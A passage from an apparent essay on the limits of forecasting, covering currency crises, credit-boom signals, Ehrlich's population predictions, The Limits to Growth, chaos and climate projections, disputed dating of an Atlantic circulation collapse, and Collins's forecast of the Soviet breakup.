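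Obstfeld's main example is Sweden, which pegged its krona to a basket of European currencies in May 1991. Swedish interest rates began to rise in early June 1992, after Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty on European union. Sweden was in recession and its banks were in trouble, but its reserves had not been draining away as they do in Krugman's model. In September the central bank raised its overnight lending rate to 500% a year and fought off a speculative attack. When another came in November, the bank sold more than 160 billion kronor's worth of foreign currency in six days, then let the krona float. Much of that money was borrowed, and Obstfeld estimated that Sweden's true reserves may have been below zero at the end. Because the government could borrow, its reserves did not set a fixed limit on how long it could defend the peg. The defence ended when the government was no longer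 willing to pay for it.

Investors did not foresee the currency crises of 1992. In a version of Flood and Garber's model where government borrowing is irregular, interest rates rise as reserves fall, because a collapse becomes more likely. That rise is an interim prediction, which should be observable before the collapse. Obstfeld checked how well investors had protected themselves before the 1992 crises. A German who kept money in one-month krona deposits from June 1991 to December 1992 lost 0.1% a year in marks, while staying in marks earned 9.7%. Pounds and lire also did worse than marks, so the interest rates on them had been too low to make up for their fall.

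Weak public finances still help to explain many other attacks. *Speculative Attacks on Pegged Exchange Rates* (Eichengreen, Rose and Wyplosz, 1994) compared periods before attacks with calmer periods in 22 countries between 1967 and 1992. Outside the European Exchange Rate Mechanism (a system of linked currencies), budget deficits, inflation and credit growth differed before attacks, as Krugman's model implies. Within the mechanism there was little difference. *Perspectives on the Recent Currency Crisis Literature* (Flood and Marion, 1998) likewise concludes that some crises may be especially hard to predict with the usual methods.

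A speculative attack on a currency can also fail when the government's finances are bad. Greece's public debt rose from about 93% to 120% of national income in 1993, and in May 1994 speculators attacked the drachma, whose gradual decline the Bank of Greece was managing. According to Flood and Kramer, the bank spent about a billion dollars, a quarter of its liquid reserves, in one week, then raised penalty rates for overnight loans to 185%, which made betting against the drachma too expensive. In 2012 it took even less to end a run on Spanish and Italian government bonds. Truthout's *The Eurozone, Back in Crisis* credits Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, with ending it by saying "whatever it takes." The same column, written about two years later, said it was hard to see how the euro's renewed troubles would end without a catastrophe, and that political constraints would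 probably keep the bank from doing enough. In 2015 the bank began buying government bonds on a large scale, and no country has left the euro since.

After the Asian crises of 1997 and 1998, Krugman (1999), in *Balance Sheets, the Transfer Problem, and Financial Crises*, conceded that currency crises can be self-fulfilling, writing "I was wrong; Maury Obstfeld was right". But a self-fulfilling crisis is hard to tell from an inevitable one, even afterwards. Investors attack a doomed peg well before its reserves would have run out, so even a government that was certain to devalue can complain that it was managing well until the speculators came.

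### How often credit booms end in crises

A credit boom can't continue forever, since borrowers have to repay their debts out of incomes that grow more slowly. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) uses data from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016 to measure how often such booms end in a banking crisis. It places a country in a "red zone" when growth over three years is in the top fifth of the sample for business debt relative to national income and in the top third for share prices. A second version uses household debt and house prices. A crisis began in about 4% of all country-years.

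| State of the economy | Crisis within one year | Within three years | Within four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom in business debt and share prices | 13% | 45% | 48% |
| Average growth in both | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| Boom in household debt and house prices | 14% | 37% | 41% |
| Average growth in both | 3% | 3% | 7% |

These are large differences, and rapid debt growth alone predicts much less. Still, most of the signals were false alarms, with no crisis following within three years in 55% of the business cases and 63% of the household ones. Few of these were just early, since allowing a fourth year raises the share followed by a crisis by only three or four percentage points. The signal also missed 36% of the crises.

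There is less evidence than the sample size suggests. Only about 75 country-years fall in the business red zone, and they cluster in consecutive years, such as 1987 to 1989 in Sweden. Many countries also had booms and crises at the same time in the 2000s. Greenwood and colleagues still get similar results when they end the sample before the 2008 crisis, and also when they set the thresholds using only data available at the time.

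The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006. Taking account of booms elsewhere, Greenwood and colleagues put the chance of an American crisis within three years at 31% in 2002 and 51% in 2006. A regulator could have responded to the 2002 warning by making banks hold more capital, but an investor who responded by betting against the banks would have waited five years for the crisis. Greenwood and colleagues conclude that regulators should ignore such warnings only if they think false alarms are far more harmful than missed crises.

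Noahpinion's *Why can't economists predict financial crises?* quotes Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, as saying that officials knew house prices were very high and thought a correction quite possible. They did not foresee the crisis that followed, a run on financial firms whose creditors had no deposit insurance. Stein's principle was enough to predict that prices would stop rising, but predicting a panic required knowing who had borrowed from whom and how quickly lenders could demand their money back.

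### Forecasters who predict a crash every year

Some forecasters predict a crisis every year, and some of them became famous in 2008. If a crisis begins in 4% of years, a forecaster who predicts one for each of 25 years has a 64% chance of being right at least once. They will never miss a crisis, but on average 24 of their 25 forecasts will be wrong. On Brier's scale, where lower is better, predicting a crisis with certainty every year scores 1.92, while giving the base rate of 4% scores 0.08. Noahpinion notes that people who claim crises are easy to see coming have kept predicting new ones since 2008, and that these predictions have not held up.

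We can judge such a forecaster by whether their warnings change over time. The red-zone signal gives many false alarms, but it is useful because it is usually off and a crisis is several times more likely when it is on.

An investor who is eventually right about a crash may still not profit from it. In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked in a speech whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high. The S&P 500 index of American shares stood at about 744. It doubled by March 2000 and then crashed, but at its lowest point, in October 2002, it was still at 777. Someone who sold on the day of the speech and bought back at the bottom would have paid more for the same shares than they sold them for, and missed almost six years of dividends.

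### *The Population Bomb* and a bet on metals

In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich applied the same kind of reasoning to humanity as a whole in *The Population Bomb*. The world had about 3.5 billion people, and at the growth rate of the time that number would double in about 35 years. Ehrlich calculated that 900 years of such growth would put about a hundred people on every square yard of the Earth's surface. Growth therefore had to stop, through either fewer births or more deaths. Since many poor countries were already short of food, Ehrlich believed it was too late to prevent a rise in deaths. The book opened with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over" and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever crash programmes governments began.

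Famines in the 1970s, including those in Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cambodia, killed a few million people, but the world's death rate fell. Ehrlich had doubted that India could ever feed itself, but farmers there were already planting new high-yielding varieties of wheat, and their harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Since the early 1960s, the world's cereal harvest has more than tripled, while the world's population has grown a little over two and a half times. Women now have between two and three children on average, down from about five in 1968, and the population is growing by less than 1% a year.

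Ehrlich was right that growth of 2% a year could not continue for 900 years, but that didn't support his prediction of famine in the 1970s. To predict famine within a decade, he also had to assume that harvests would grow more slowly than the population and that birth rates would not fall in time. Both assumptions were about what would happen before growth reached its limit, and harvests grew faster than he had assumed. In a 2009 essay, Paul and Anne Ehrlich defended the book for drawing attention to the problem and said its most serious flaw may have been too much optimism about the future.

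The economist Julian Simon argued instead that scarcity raises prices, which leads people to find more of a resource, use less of it or replace it with something else. In 1980 he offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich and the physicists John Holdren and John Harte accepted. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the total price, adjusted for inflation, was higher after ten years, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it was lower, they would pay him. The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

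Simon was also lucky. In 2010 the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski worked out who would have won the same bet in other ten-year periods since 1900, and found that Ehrlich would have won about six times out of ten. Metal prices were high in 1980 and a deep recession followed. Tin fell partly because an international council that had been supporting its price ran out of money in 1985, much as a currency peg can collapse when a central bank runs out of reserves. Prices over a single decade depend so much on such events that the bet was a poor test of either theory. Ehrlich's forecast of famine had already failed, however, and the reanalysis of metal prices doesn't change that.

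### *The Limits to Growth*

In 1972 Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens published *The Limits to Growth*, a study for the Club of Rome, an international group of businesspeople, officials and scientists. The study used a computer model, World3, that tracks population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources and calculates how each affects the others. More industry, for example, raises food production but also uses up resources and causes pollution, which later reduces harvests and shortens lives. *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) compares World3 to present-day forecasts of catastrophe from AI.

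The main forecast in *The Limits to Growth* was conditional and much more cautious than Ehrlich's. If growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and the most likely result was a sudden and uncontrollable fall in population and industrial capacity. In the model's "standard run", industry declines early in the twenty-first century because resources become too expensive to extract, and population falls some decades later. When the team doubled the resources in the model, pollution caused the collapse instead. When they added pollution controls, food ran short. They concluded that if one limit were removed, growth would only continue until it reached another.

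The book also explained why even a large error in estimating a resource makes little difference. If known reserves would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows at rate r, they will last

T = ln(1 + rs)/r

years. Copper reserves in the book were enough for 36 years at constant use. With use growing by 4.6% a year, they would last 21 years. Five times as much copper would last only 48 years, until about 2020.

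The book presented such numbers as illustrations of exponential growth, so critics are unfair when they quote them, as they often have, as failed predictions that the world would run out of copper or oil before 2000. The numbers do show how the reasoning can go wrong when reserves grow or the growth in use slows. Reserves are the part of a resource that companies have found and can extract at a profit, and companies have little reason to look for copper that they won't need for fifty years. Since the early 1970s they have mined about twice the copper reserves listed in the book, and known reserves are now about three times what they were then, for a total of roughly five times the original figure. Even that much would have run out around 2020 if use had kept growing by 4.6% a year, but it grew by about 2%.

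In 1973 researchers at the University of Sussex tested how much the collapse in World3 depended on fixed limits. When they assumed that technology would improve resource supplies, pollution control and farming by a percent or two a year, the collapse disappeared. Meadows and colleagues replied that such improvements don't happen by themselves but take money and time, and that no technology can expand a physical limit forever. The Sussex runs showed that the forecast of collapse depended on assuming technology would not keep up, though they didn't show that it would.

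Defenders of World3 also point to its record. In 2008 the Australian physicist Graham Turner compared the model with thirty years of data and found that the standard run fitted well. In 2021 the analyst Gaya Herrington found that two other runs fitted better. One starts with twice the resources and collapses from pollution, while in the other, rapid technical progress prevents the worst of the decline. Herrington noted that growth stops within about a decade in both.

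This record is better than many critics admit, but it is weak evidence for a collapse. Nearly all the runs show population and industry growing until about now, and a forecast that extended the trends of 1970 with a gradual slowdown would also have matched the data. The runs differ mainly after 2020, so the next few decades will test them much better than the last five have.

### Limits that move

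Suppose a trend grows at rate r towards a limit that is now k times as high, while the limit itself grows at rate g. The trend reaches it after

T = ln(k)/(r − g)

years if r is greater than g, and never if it isn't. Take a trend that grows by 2% a year, with a limit at four times its present level. If the limit is fixed, the trend reaches it in 69 years. If the limit grows by 1% a year, that takes 139 years, and at 1.5% it takes 277. At 2% it never happens. Anyone who reasons from a limit therefore has to show that it is fixed, or that it will move more slowly than the trend for the whole period. Errors about k matter less. Doubling it adds 35 years when the limit is fixed, but doesn't change the outcome.

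Some limits do pass this test. If the world's energy use kept growing by 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century, then in about 400 years it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. No invention will make the Earth intercept more sunlight, and long before then the waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable. Growth in energy use on Earth must therefore slow. That doesn't imply a disaster, since energy use in many rich countries has already stopped growing without one.

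To predict a collapse, a forecaster also has to show that people will pass the limit before they notice it or can slow down, and that passing it does lasting damage. Meadows and colleagues built both assumptions into World3, where pollution takes years to do harm and overworked land loses its fertility. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador. Fleets caught about 800,000 tonnes there in 1968, far more than the stock could replace. Canada later set its own quotas from surveys that overestimated the stock, and better-equipped boats kept finding the remaining shoals, so catches held up while the stock shrank. When the government closed the fishery in 1992, about 1% of the cod remained and some 30,000 people lost their work. The ban was meant to last two years but lasted more than thirty.

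## Predictable averages in chaotic systems: weather, climate and tipping points

A forecaster may understand the forces on a system well and still be unable to predict its values from one moment to the next. But the average of those values may be predictable. One line of arithmetic can show how this happens.

### Unpredictable steps, predictable average

Take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by one minus itself, then multiply the result by 4:

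x → 4x(1 − x)

Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, then 0.54, 0.99 and 0.02. It involves no chance, so someone who knew the starting number exactly could work out every later one. In practice the number has to be rounded, and the error doubles at each step on average. An error of one part in ten billion grows to 2³³ × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 0.86, in 33 steps. That is most of the available range, and after that the forecast is no better than a guess. Measuring the start a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten steps. Mathematicians call a system chaotic when tiny differences grow exponentially like this while the values stay within bounds.

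A change of variable shows how the information is lost. If x is written as sin²(πθ), with θ between 0 and 1, the rule doubles θ and drops any whole-number part. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so each step removes the first digit after the point. Someone who knows θ to 33 binary digits has none left after 33 steps.

The long-run average of x is 0.5 from almost any start, because θ spends equal time in equal parts of its range and sin² averages one half over that range. The rare exceptions include a start at 0.75, which the rule leaves unchanged. Single values are usually far from 0.5, with only 13% falling between 0.4 and 0.6 and about 41% falling below 0.1 or above 0.9. The average over 100 steps typically misses 0.5 by about 0.035, and the average over 10,000 steps by about 0.0035.

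### Why small irregularities cancel

Around 1900 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré asked why a roulette wheel stops on red about half the time, even though nobody knows how hard the croupier will push it. Suppose the wheel has 36 equal sectors, alternately red and black. A slightly harder push carries it from a red sector to the next black one, and two such similar pushes are almost equally likely. The wheel is therefore nearly as likely to stop on each red sector as on the black one next to it, so red comes up about half the time.

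The croupier's habits hardly affect the chance of red. Suppose the total distance the wheel turns varies over a range of two full turns, and the probability is highest in the middle of that range and falls evenly on both sides. On a wheel with 36 sectors, the chance of red is then within about three percentage points of one half, wherever the middle is. With 360 sectors, it is within 0.3 points. The argument fails if the croupier can aim to within a sector.

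In *Bigger than Chaos* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens extends this reasoning to gases and animal populations. He calls a process microconstant if the same proportion of starting conditions within every small range lead to a given outcome. That outcome then occurs with the same frequency for almost any smooth spread of starting conditions. Whether a particular rabbit meets a fox depends on many details of where both animals went that day, but the rabbits' death rate can still be steady.

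A steady rate also requires individual outcomes to be largely independent. In a run on a currency, investors sell because others are selling, so the irregularities reinforce each other instead of cancelling out.

### Lorenz's two kinds of prediction

If someone repaints a third of the black sectors red, spread evenly around the wheel, red will come up two-thirds of the time. Each spin is as unpredictable as before, but the effect of the change is easy to forecast. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz drew the same distinction for the atmosphere in *Climatic Predictability* (1975). In his terms, predictions of the first kind concern the order in which future states will occur. Predictions of the second kind concern how the statistics would differ under changed conditions, such as a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air. He pointed out that an answer to that question would become a prediction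 of the first kind only if someone also predicted that carbon dioxide would double, so a prediction of the second kind is a conditional forecast.

Forecasting climate change depends on both the climate's starting state and outside influences on it. *On the accuracy with which the lower boundary conditions can be determined* (2009) quotes the physicist Klaus Hasselmann, who called it a mixed problem. The present state of the oceans influences the next few years, while greenhouse gases matter more as the decades pass.

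Even when a system's average has been stable, a forecaster needs a theory of how a force acts on the system to predict the effect of changing that force. Suppose someone has recorded the average of x → 4x(1 − x) for years and then replaces the 4 with 3.83. The chaos disappears, and the numbers settle into a repeating cycle of roughly 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96. No one could have predicted this from the past averages alone.

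### How far ahead weather forecasts work

In the simulations that Lorenz reviewed in 1975, small errors in the state of the atmosphere doubled every two to four days. Better instruments could not fully solve the problem, because errors in features too small for the models to resolve would reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they would produce errors in the large-scale weather of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind speed, which would then double every three days. Lorenz concluded that day-to-day weather could never be forecast more than "a few weeks" ahead.

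In the logistic map (the rule above), each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by one more step, without limit. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that the atmosphere may be less predictable than this, because errors grow faster at smaller scales. If one improvement in measurement adds three days to the forecast, the next adds a day and a half, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, any number of such improvements will add less than six days in total.

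Forecasts of large-scale weather patterns are now useful up to about ten days ahead. Before AI models arrived, that range grew by roughly one day per decade. The AI models learn from about forty years of reconstructed weather instead of solving the equations of motion. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which forecasts up to ten days ahead, beat the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures. In 2024 the company's GenCast, which gives probabilities up to fifteen days ahead, beat the centre's own probability forecasts on 97% of 1,320 measures. The centre began running an AI model alongside its physical one in February 2025.

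These gains all fall within the limit of a few weeks that Lorenz estimated. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim tested whether forecasts could keep some skill beyond that limit. They adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions until its forecasts fitted the weather that followed, and the forecasts then kept some skill for more than thirty days. Forecasters can't make these adjustments in advance because they require observations of the later weather, and some of the adjustments may have compensated for flaws in the model. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that another AI model, Pangu-Weather, failed to reproduce the fast growth of very small errors. A model with that flaw would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

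### Warming from the balance of energy

Forecasts of global warming start from the amount of energy entering and leaving the Earth. Averaged over its surface, the planet absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, and it must radiate the same amount back to space to keep a steady temperature. A body at temperature T radiates σT⁴ per square metre, where σ is a known constant, so 240 watts corresponds to 255 kelvin, or −18°C. The surface is about 33 degrees warmer than that because greenhouse gases absorb its heat and radiate to space from higher, colder air.

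If carbon dioxide rises from C₀ to C, the outgoing heat falls by about

F = 5.35 ln(C/C₀)

watts per square metre, which is 3.7 watts for a doubling. The Earth then warms until it radiates the missing amount. Each degree of warming adds 4σT³, or about 3.8 watts, so a doubling would cause about 1°C of warming if nothing else changed.

Warming causes other changes that add to it. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is also a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground. If each degree of warming causes a further f degrees, one initial degree becomes 1/(1 − f) degrees in total. An f of 0.6 gives 2.5°C and an f of 0.75 gives 4°C, the range that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) judged likely in 2021. Most of the uncertainty comes from clouds. The calculation doesn't require knowing the weather on any date.

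Some of these projections are now old enough to check. In 1970 the climate scientist Syukuro Manabe projected 0.57°C of warming by 2000, and thermometers recorded about half a degree. James Hansen of NASA was less accurate in 1988. The world warmed only about two-thirds as much as in his middle scenario, mainly because methane and the gases in refrigerators and spray cans built up more slowly than he had assumed. In 2019 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared seventeen projections published between 1970 and 2007 with what followed. Ten matched the observed warming. Fourteen matched when they compared the warming per unit of added greenhouse effect, which removes errors about future emissions. Scientists had therefore predicted how much warming a given rise in greenhouse gases would cause better than they had predicted the rise itself.

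The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in June 1991 also tested climate models. It spread a sunlight-reflecting haze around the world, and Hansen's group forecast a temporary cooling of about half a degree. Roughly that much followed. An interim prediction that Manabe and Richard Wetherald made in 1967 was tested over a longer period. In their model, extra carbon dioxide warmed the surface but cooled the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins some ten to fifteen kilometres up, whereas a brighter sun would have warmed both. Balloons and satellites have since recorded the stratosphere cooling.

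Over shorter periods the projections can be badly wrong. The surface warmed slowly between 1998 and 2012, partly because the Pacific took up more heat than usual, and 111 of the 114 simulations the IPCC examined showed more warming than was measured. Warming later sped up, and by 2023–2025 temperatures were close to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, according to *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026). Natural swings of a tenth or two of a degree from year to year can hide a trend of 0.2°C per decade for ten years or more. A forecaster who is right about the trend can therefore be wrong about the year in which warming will pass a given level.

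### Dating the collapse of an ocean current

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, carries warm, salty surface water north. In the far north the water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) describes the effects a collapse would have, including dramatic cooling in northern Europe.

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) might collapse because it partly sustains itself. It carries salt north, which makes the water there dense enough to sink. A weaker current carries less salt, so less water sinks and the current weakens further. The circulation may therefore have two stable states, one strong and one weak or absent. Climate scientists call the threshold between such states a tipping point.

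Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, tried to work out when the AMOC would reach its threshold. They assumed that its strength X follows the equation

dX = −(A(X − m)² + λ)dt + σ dB

where σ dB stands for random disturbances, A and m are constants, and λ is a negative number that rises towards zero as outside conditions worsen. While λ is below zero, the circulation has a stable state and returns to it after a disturbance at the rate α = 2√(A|λ|). At zero the stable state disappears.

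As α shrinks, disturbances fade more slowly, so the current varies more and each month resembles the last more closely. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated α from these two changes. They assumed that |λ| shrinks along a straight line. Since α² is proportional to |λ|, they could extend the line to estimate when it reaches zero. The AMOC has been measured continuously only since 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures in part of the North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a substitute. They subtracted twice the global average from these temperatures to remove the effect of general warming.

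The best-fitting line begins to fall in 1924 and reaches zero 133 years later, in 2057. On this line, |λ| had lost 72% of its original size by 2020. If the true loss by then had been 50%, the same method would put the year it reaches zero at 2116.

A second method fits the equation directly. It produced the range that made headlines, given as 2025 to 2095 in a press report reproduced in beSpacific's *Gulf stream could collapse as early as 2025*. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2024), in *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023*, later disclosed a coding error that moved the estimate by eight years. The corrected estimate for the collapse is 2065, with a 95% range of 2037 to 2109. Subtracting the global average once instead of twice changes the estimate more than the error did, moving the date to 2123 and the end of the range to 2288.

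*Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2024) applied the second method to 10,000 artificial records from a system that has no tipping point. The method produced a collapse date every time because it assumes that a collapse is coming. Its 95% range does not account for the chance that this assumption is wrong.

Part of the apparent rise in variability is also artificial, because ships took few temperature measurements in the early decades and the software that filled the gaps smoothed the early data. When Ben-Yami and colleagues used other temperature records and other substitutes for the AMOC, the dates ranged from the 2000s to beyond 4700. Once they allowed for measurement errors, the range was from 2050 to never. The straight line is also a doubtful guide to the future. One argument for it relies on the steady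 rise in the logarithm of atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1850, which would continue only in the most extreme emissions scenario.

Ben-Yami and colleagues argue that detecting a loss of stability in the AMOC takes fewer assumptions than dating a collapse, and that the evidence for such a loss is still statistically significant. But *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61 experts at a June 2026 workshop broadly agreed that statistical warning signs are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world.

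Lohmann (2026) gives several reasons for doubt in *Predicting tipping points*. Greenhouse gases are building up faster than the deep ocean responds, so a clear signal might appear only long after the point of no return. Even a genuine signal would not show what comes next, which could be a partial collapse where water stops sinking in one region but not another. Seismologists can test their methods on past earthquakes, but nobody has observed the AMOC collapse under human-caused warming. Lohmann therefore thinks a very strong theory should come first.

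### Agreement on weakening, disagreement on collapse

The experts at the workshop agreed on one outcome forecast, that the AMOC will weaken as the world warms. They disagreed about whether it has already weakened since 1850 and whether any realistic amount of warming could push it past a tipping point.

Specialists still disagree widely about whether the AMOC has slowed, as two papers from November 2026 show. *The balance of evidence indicates a slowing AMOC* (2026) illustrates its case with Bayes' rule, starting from a 50% chance that the current has slowed. One line of evidence raises this to 69%. A second, a build-up of salt in the South Atlantic that is four times as likely if the current has slowed as if it has not, raises it to about 90%. This assumes the two lines of evidence are independent, and the rise would be smaller if they shared a source of error. *Is AMOC collapse too unstable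 in climate models?* (2026) finds that modern ocean observations cover too short a period to confirm or refute a weakening.

Researchers have also looked for warning signs in the physics of the current. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) added fresh water to a full climate model until the AMOC collapsed. Before the collapse, the amount of fresh water that the current carried across the southern edge of the Atlantic reached a minimum. They think reconstructions of the real ocean suggest that the AMOC is also heading towards collapse, but this gives no date. In a more detailed ocean simulation, described in van Westen and Dijkstra's *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (2026), the Gulf Stream jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the collapse. Satellites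 can check for such a jump before any real collapse. So far they show a northward trend since 1993, which fits a weakening current but is much weaker evidence of an approaching collapse than a sudden jump would be.

The speed of warming may matter as much as the amount. Live Science's *The pace of climate change matters more than overall heat* (2026) describes simulations in which the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) kept its strength beyond 5°C of slow warming but could tip at 2°C when warming was fast. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* estimates that a collapse could begin at about 2.5°C, perhaps around 2060. If speed matters this much, no single temperature marks the threshold, and forecasting a collapse requires forecasting emissions year by year.

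Mehling, Bellomo and colleagues got a different result with another model in *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* (2026). They combined very high emissions with heavy melting in Greenland and ran the simulation to 2300. The AMOC weakened to about 3.5 million cubic metres of water per second, close to the 80% loss that some researchers count as a collapse. But it declined in step with emissions, without a sudden drop, and recovered when they brought carbon dioxide back down. Europe could therefore lose most of the current without the AMOC passing a tipping point.

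### Staying within the tested range

Lorenz remarked in 1975 that anyone could make an excellent forecast a century ahead by predicting that the next ice age would not yet have begun. He also suspected that the Earth might have two climates, glacial and interglacial, with short transitions between them. Averages within either climate could be steady for thousands of years and still be useless for predicting a switch to the other. He warned that formulas fitted to today's climate, such as those linking temperature to how much sunlight the Earth reflects, could fail outside the range of their data.

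Confidence in an average therefore requires a known force, a theory of the response that has passed tests, and a system that stays within the range of conditions where the theory was tested. The forecast that July will be warmer than January in Paris meets all three requirements and is tested again every year. Projections of global temperature for the next few decades largely meet them too, for a given path of emissions. Projections for a world 4°C warmer are less secure, because the feedbacks would operate at temperatures outside the thermometer record.

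A forecast of when the AMOC will collapse meets only the first condition, and only partly, because nobody knows how much fresh water will reach the North Atlantic or how fast. A collapse would by definition take the circulation out of the regime in which all the direct measurements were made, so better statistics on that regime can't replace a theory of the threshold. People who compare another forecast with climate science, as some do in the dispute over AI, should say whether it resembles the forecast of warming or of the collapse.

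## Many routes to the same end: revolutions and the collapse of states

If foxes overrun a field, a rabbit that escapes one fox will probably meet another. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel used this example in his 1981 book *Forms of Explanation*. The number of foxes explains why some rabbit dies, but not why this rabbit died on Tuesday afternoon, which depends on where it and the fox were. The rabbit would probably have died even if it had taken another path, but someone who knew only the details of that meeting might conclude otherwise.

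Some political forecasters reason the same way. They argue that a government has become so weak that many different shocks could bring it down, so it matters little which one comes first.

### Varying the triggers

In *Historical contingency* (1997), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem defines historical necessity as insensitivity to initial conditions. A result is more contingent the more a small change at the start would have altered it. Necessity in this sense comes in degrees. It also differs from causation, since every value in a chaotic system has a cause, yet the later values are highly contingent. *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science* frames the same idea as whether all or most possible histories converge on what actually happened.

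A reader can test a forecast by varying the triggers and checking whether the outcome would still happen. Suppose someone forecasts that a dry forest will burn this summer. Without lightning, a campfire could still start the fire, and without campers, a fallen power line could. The reader should also vary what all these routes have in common, which here is the dryness of the forest, because a month of heavy rain would prevent every one of these fires.

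Suppose there are five independent ways for a fire to start, each with a 30% chance in a dry summer. The chance of at least one fire is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and removing one of the five only lowers it to 76%. But if there is a 50% chance that the summer is wet and nothing burns, the chance of a fire with all five halves to 42%.

The description of the outcome has to stay fixed during the test, because a forecaster who can reword it afterwards can make almost anything pass. For example, "the forest will burn" may pass where "the forest will burn in July" fails.

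History happens only once, so nobody can run the test on a real state, and the answer has to come from a theory or from similar cases. Understanding Society's *Large predictions in history* (2013) gives four reasons to expect many political forecasts to fail: causes interact in unpredictable ways, results depend on where a society starts, accidents such as the harsh Russian winter of 1812 can change the course of events, and people act to avert what they foresee. Deliberate action is especially hard for forecasters to handle because it can close many routes to the same outcome at once.

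### Collins's forecast of the Soviet collapse

In 1980 the American sociologist Randall Collins began giving lectures in which he forecast that the Soviet Union would break up. The forecast came from a theory of state power that he had published two years earlier. Brzechczyn, in *O dwóch prognozach upadku realnego socjalizmu*, a Polish comparison of two forecasts of the fall of communism, sets out its five principles:

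- States with larger populations and greater total output tend to expand at the expense of smaller and poorer ones.
- States with few neighbours and natural borders, which Collins called marchland states, have an advantage over states in the middle of a region.
- A state in the middle that faces enemies on several fronts tends to break apart.
- When marchland states confront a state in the middle, they absorb it or turn it into a buffer.
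- An empire disintegrates if military control costs more than its resources can support.

Welsh points out in *Collins Five Principles Of The Expansion And Collapse of Nations* that allies' resources count as well, so Collins compared whole blocs. In the 1970s the Soviet Union and its allies had 478 million people, against 493 million in NATO and 960 million in China. The Soviet bloc produced about $1.0 trillion a year and NATO about $3.8 trillion. The bloc had 5.5 million soldiers on active duty, and its opponents had 9.3 million. Russia had grown for centuries from a protected position on the edge of Europe, but by the 1950s it was in the middle, with rivals to the west, south and east.

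Collins also expected the breakup to begin only after a military defeat or a political crisis, and then to speed up. He thought the country would split along the borders of its fifteen republics, because each already had a nominal government that could become a real one. He ruled out a popular revolution as the cause, since he thought Soviet policing and indoctrination worked well and separatist movements would grow strong only once the central government had broken down.

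The Soviet Union split into its fifteen republics in December 1991. It had not lost a major war, although its army had withdrawn from Afghanistan in 1989. Mass movements formed in the Baltic republics in 1988, when the central government was still intact but had chosen to loosen its control.

Accounts differ on when Collins expected the collapse. Tsirel (2017), in *Two forecasts by Randall Collins*, says within 30 to 50 years, so between about 2010 and 2030. Brzechczyn quotes a 1986 passage in which Collins places the long process of fragmentation in the twenty-first and twenty-second centuries. These dates may refer to different stages, but the collapse came before either range. Collins had not claimed much precision. In *The future decline of the Russian Empire* (1986), the chapter in which he finally published the forecast, he explains that geopolitical patterns unfold over fifty years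 to several centuries, while borders change suddenly, usually because of wars.

In a 1995 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, Collins argued that sociologists can predict large political changes if they have the right theory and accurate data, and he gave this forecast as a successful example. Tsirel thinks the theory captured an important part of the process but missed the main cause, which was that the Soviet Union was visibly losing the economic contest with capitalism that Marxist doctrine required socialism to win. The sociologist Stephen Sanderson (1995) agreed in an online discussion that Collins had made the prediction, but added that it might have been "a piece of luck".

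Others also forecast the collapse, for different reasons. The Polish philosopher Leszek Nowak did so around 1980, using a theory in which the main force was the resistance of ordinary citizens, which Collins had ruled out. In a 1970 essay, the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik asked whether the country would survive until 1984. He was right that it would collapse, but wrong about much of how it would happen. Democracy Digest's *How great powers fall apart* lists his reasons, among them a war with China that never came and police violence that would set the nationalities against one another.

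Theories with very different mechanisms all predicted the collapse of the Soviet Union, so the collapse gives little support to any single one. If the country had several serious weaknesses, though, it could have fallen by several routes, and each forecaster may have seen one of them.

### Would the Soviet Union have fallen anyway?

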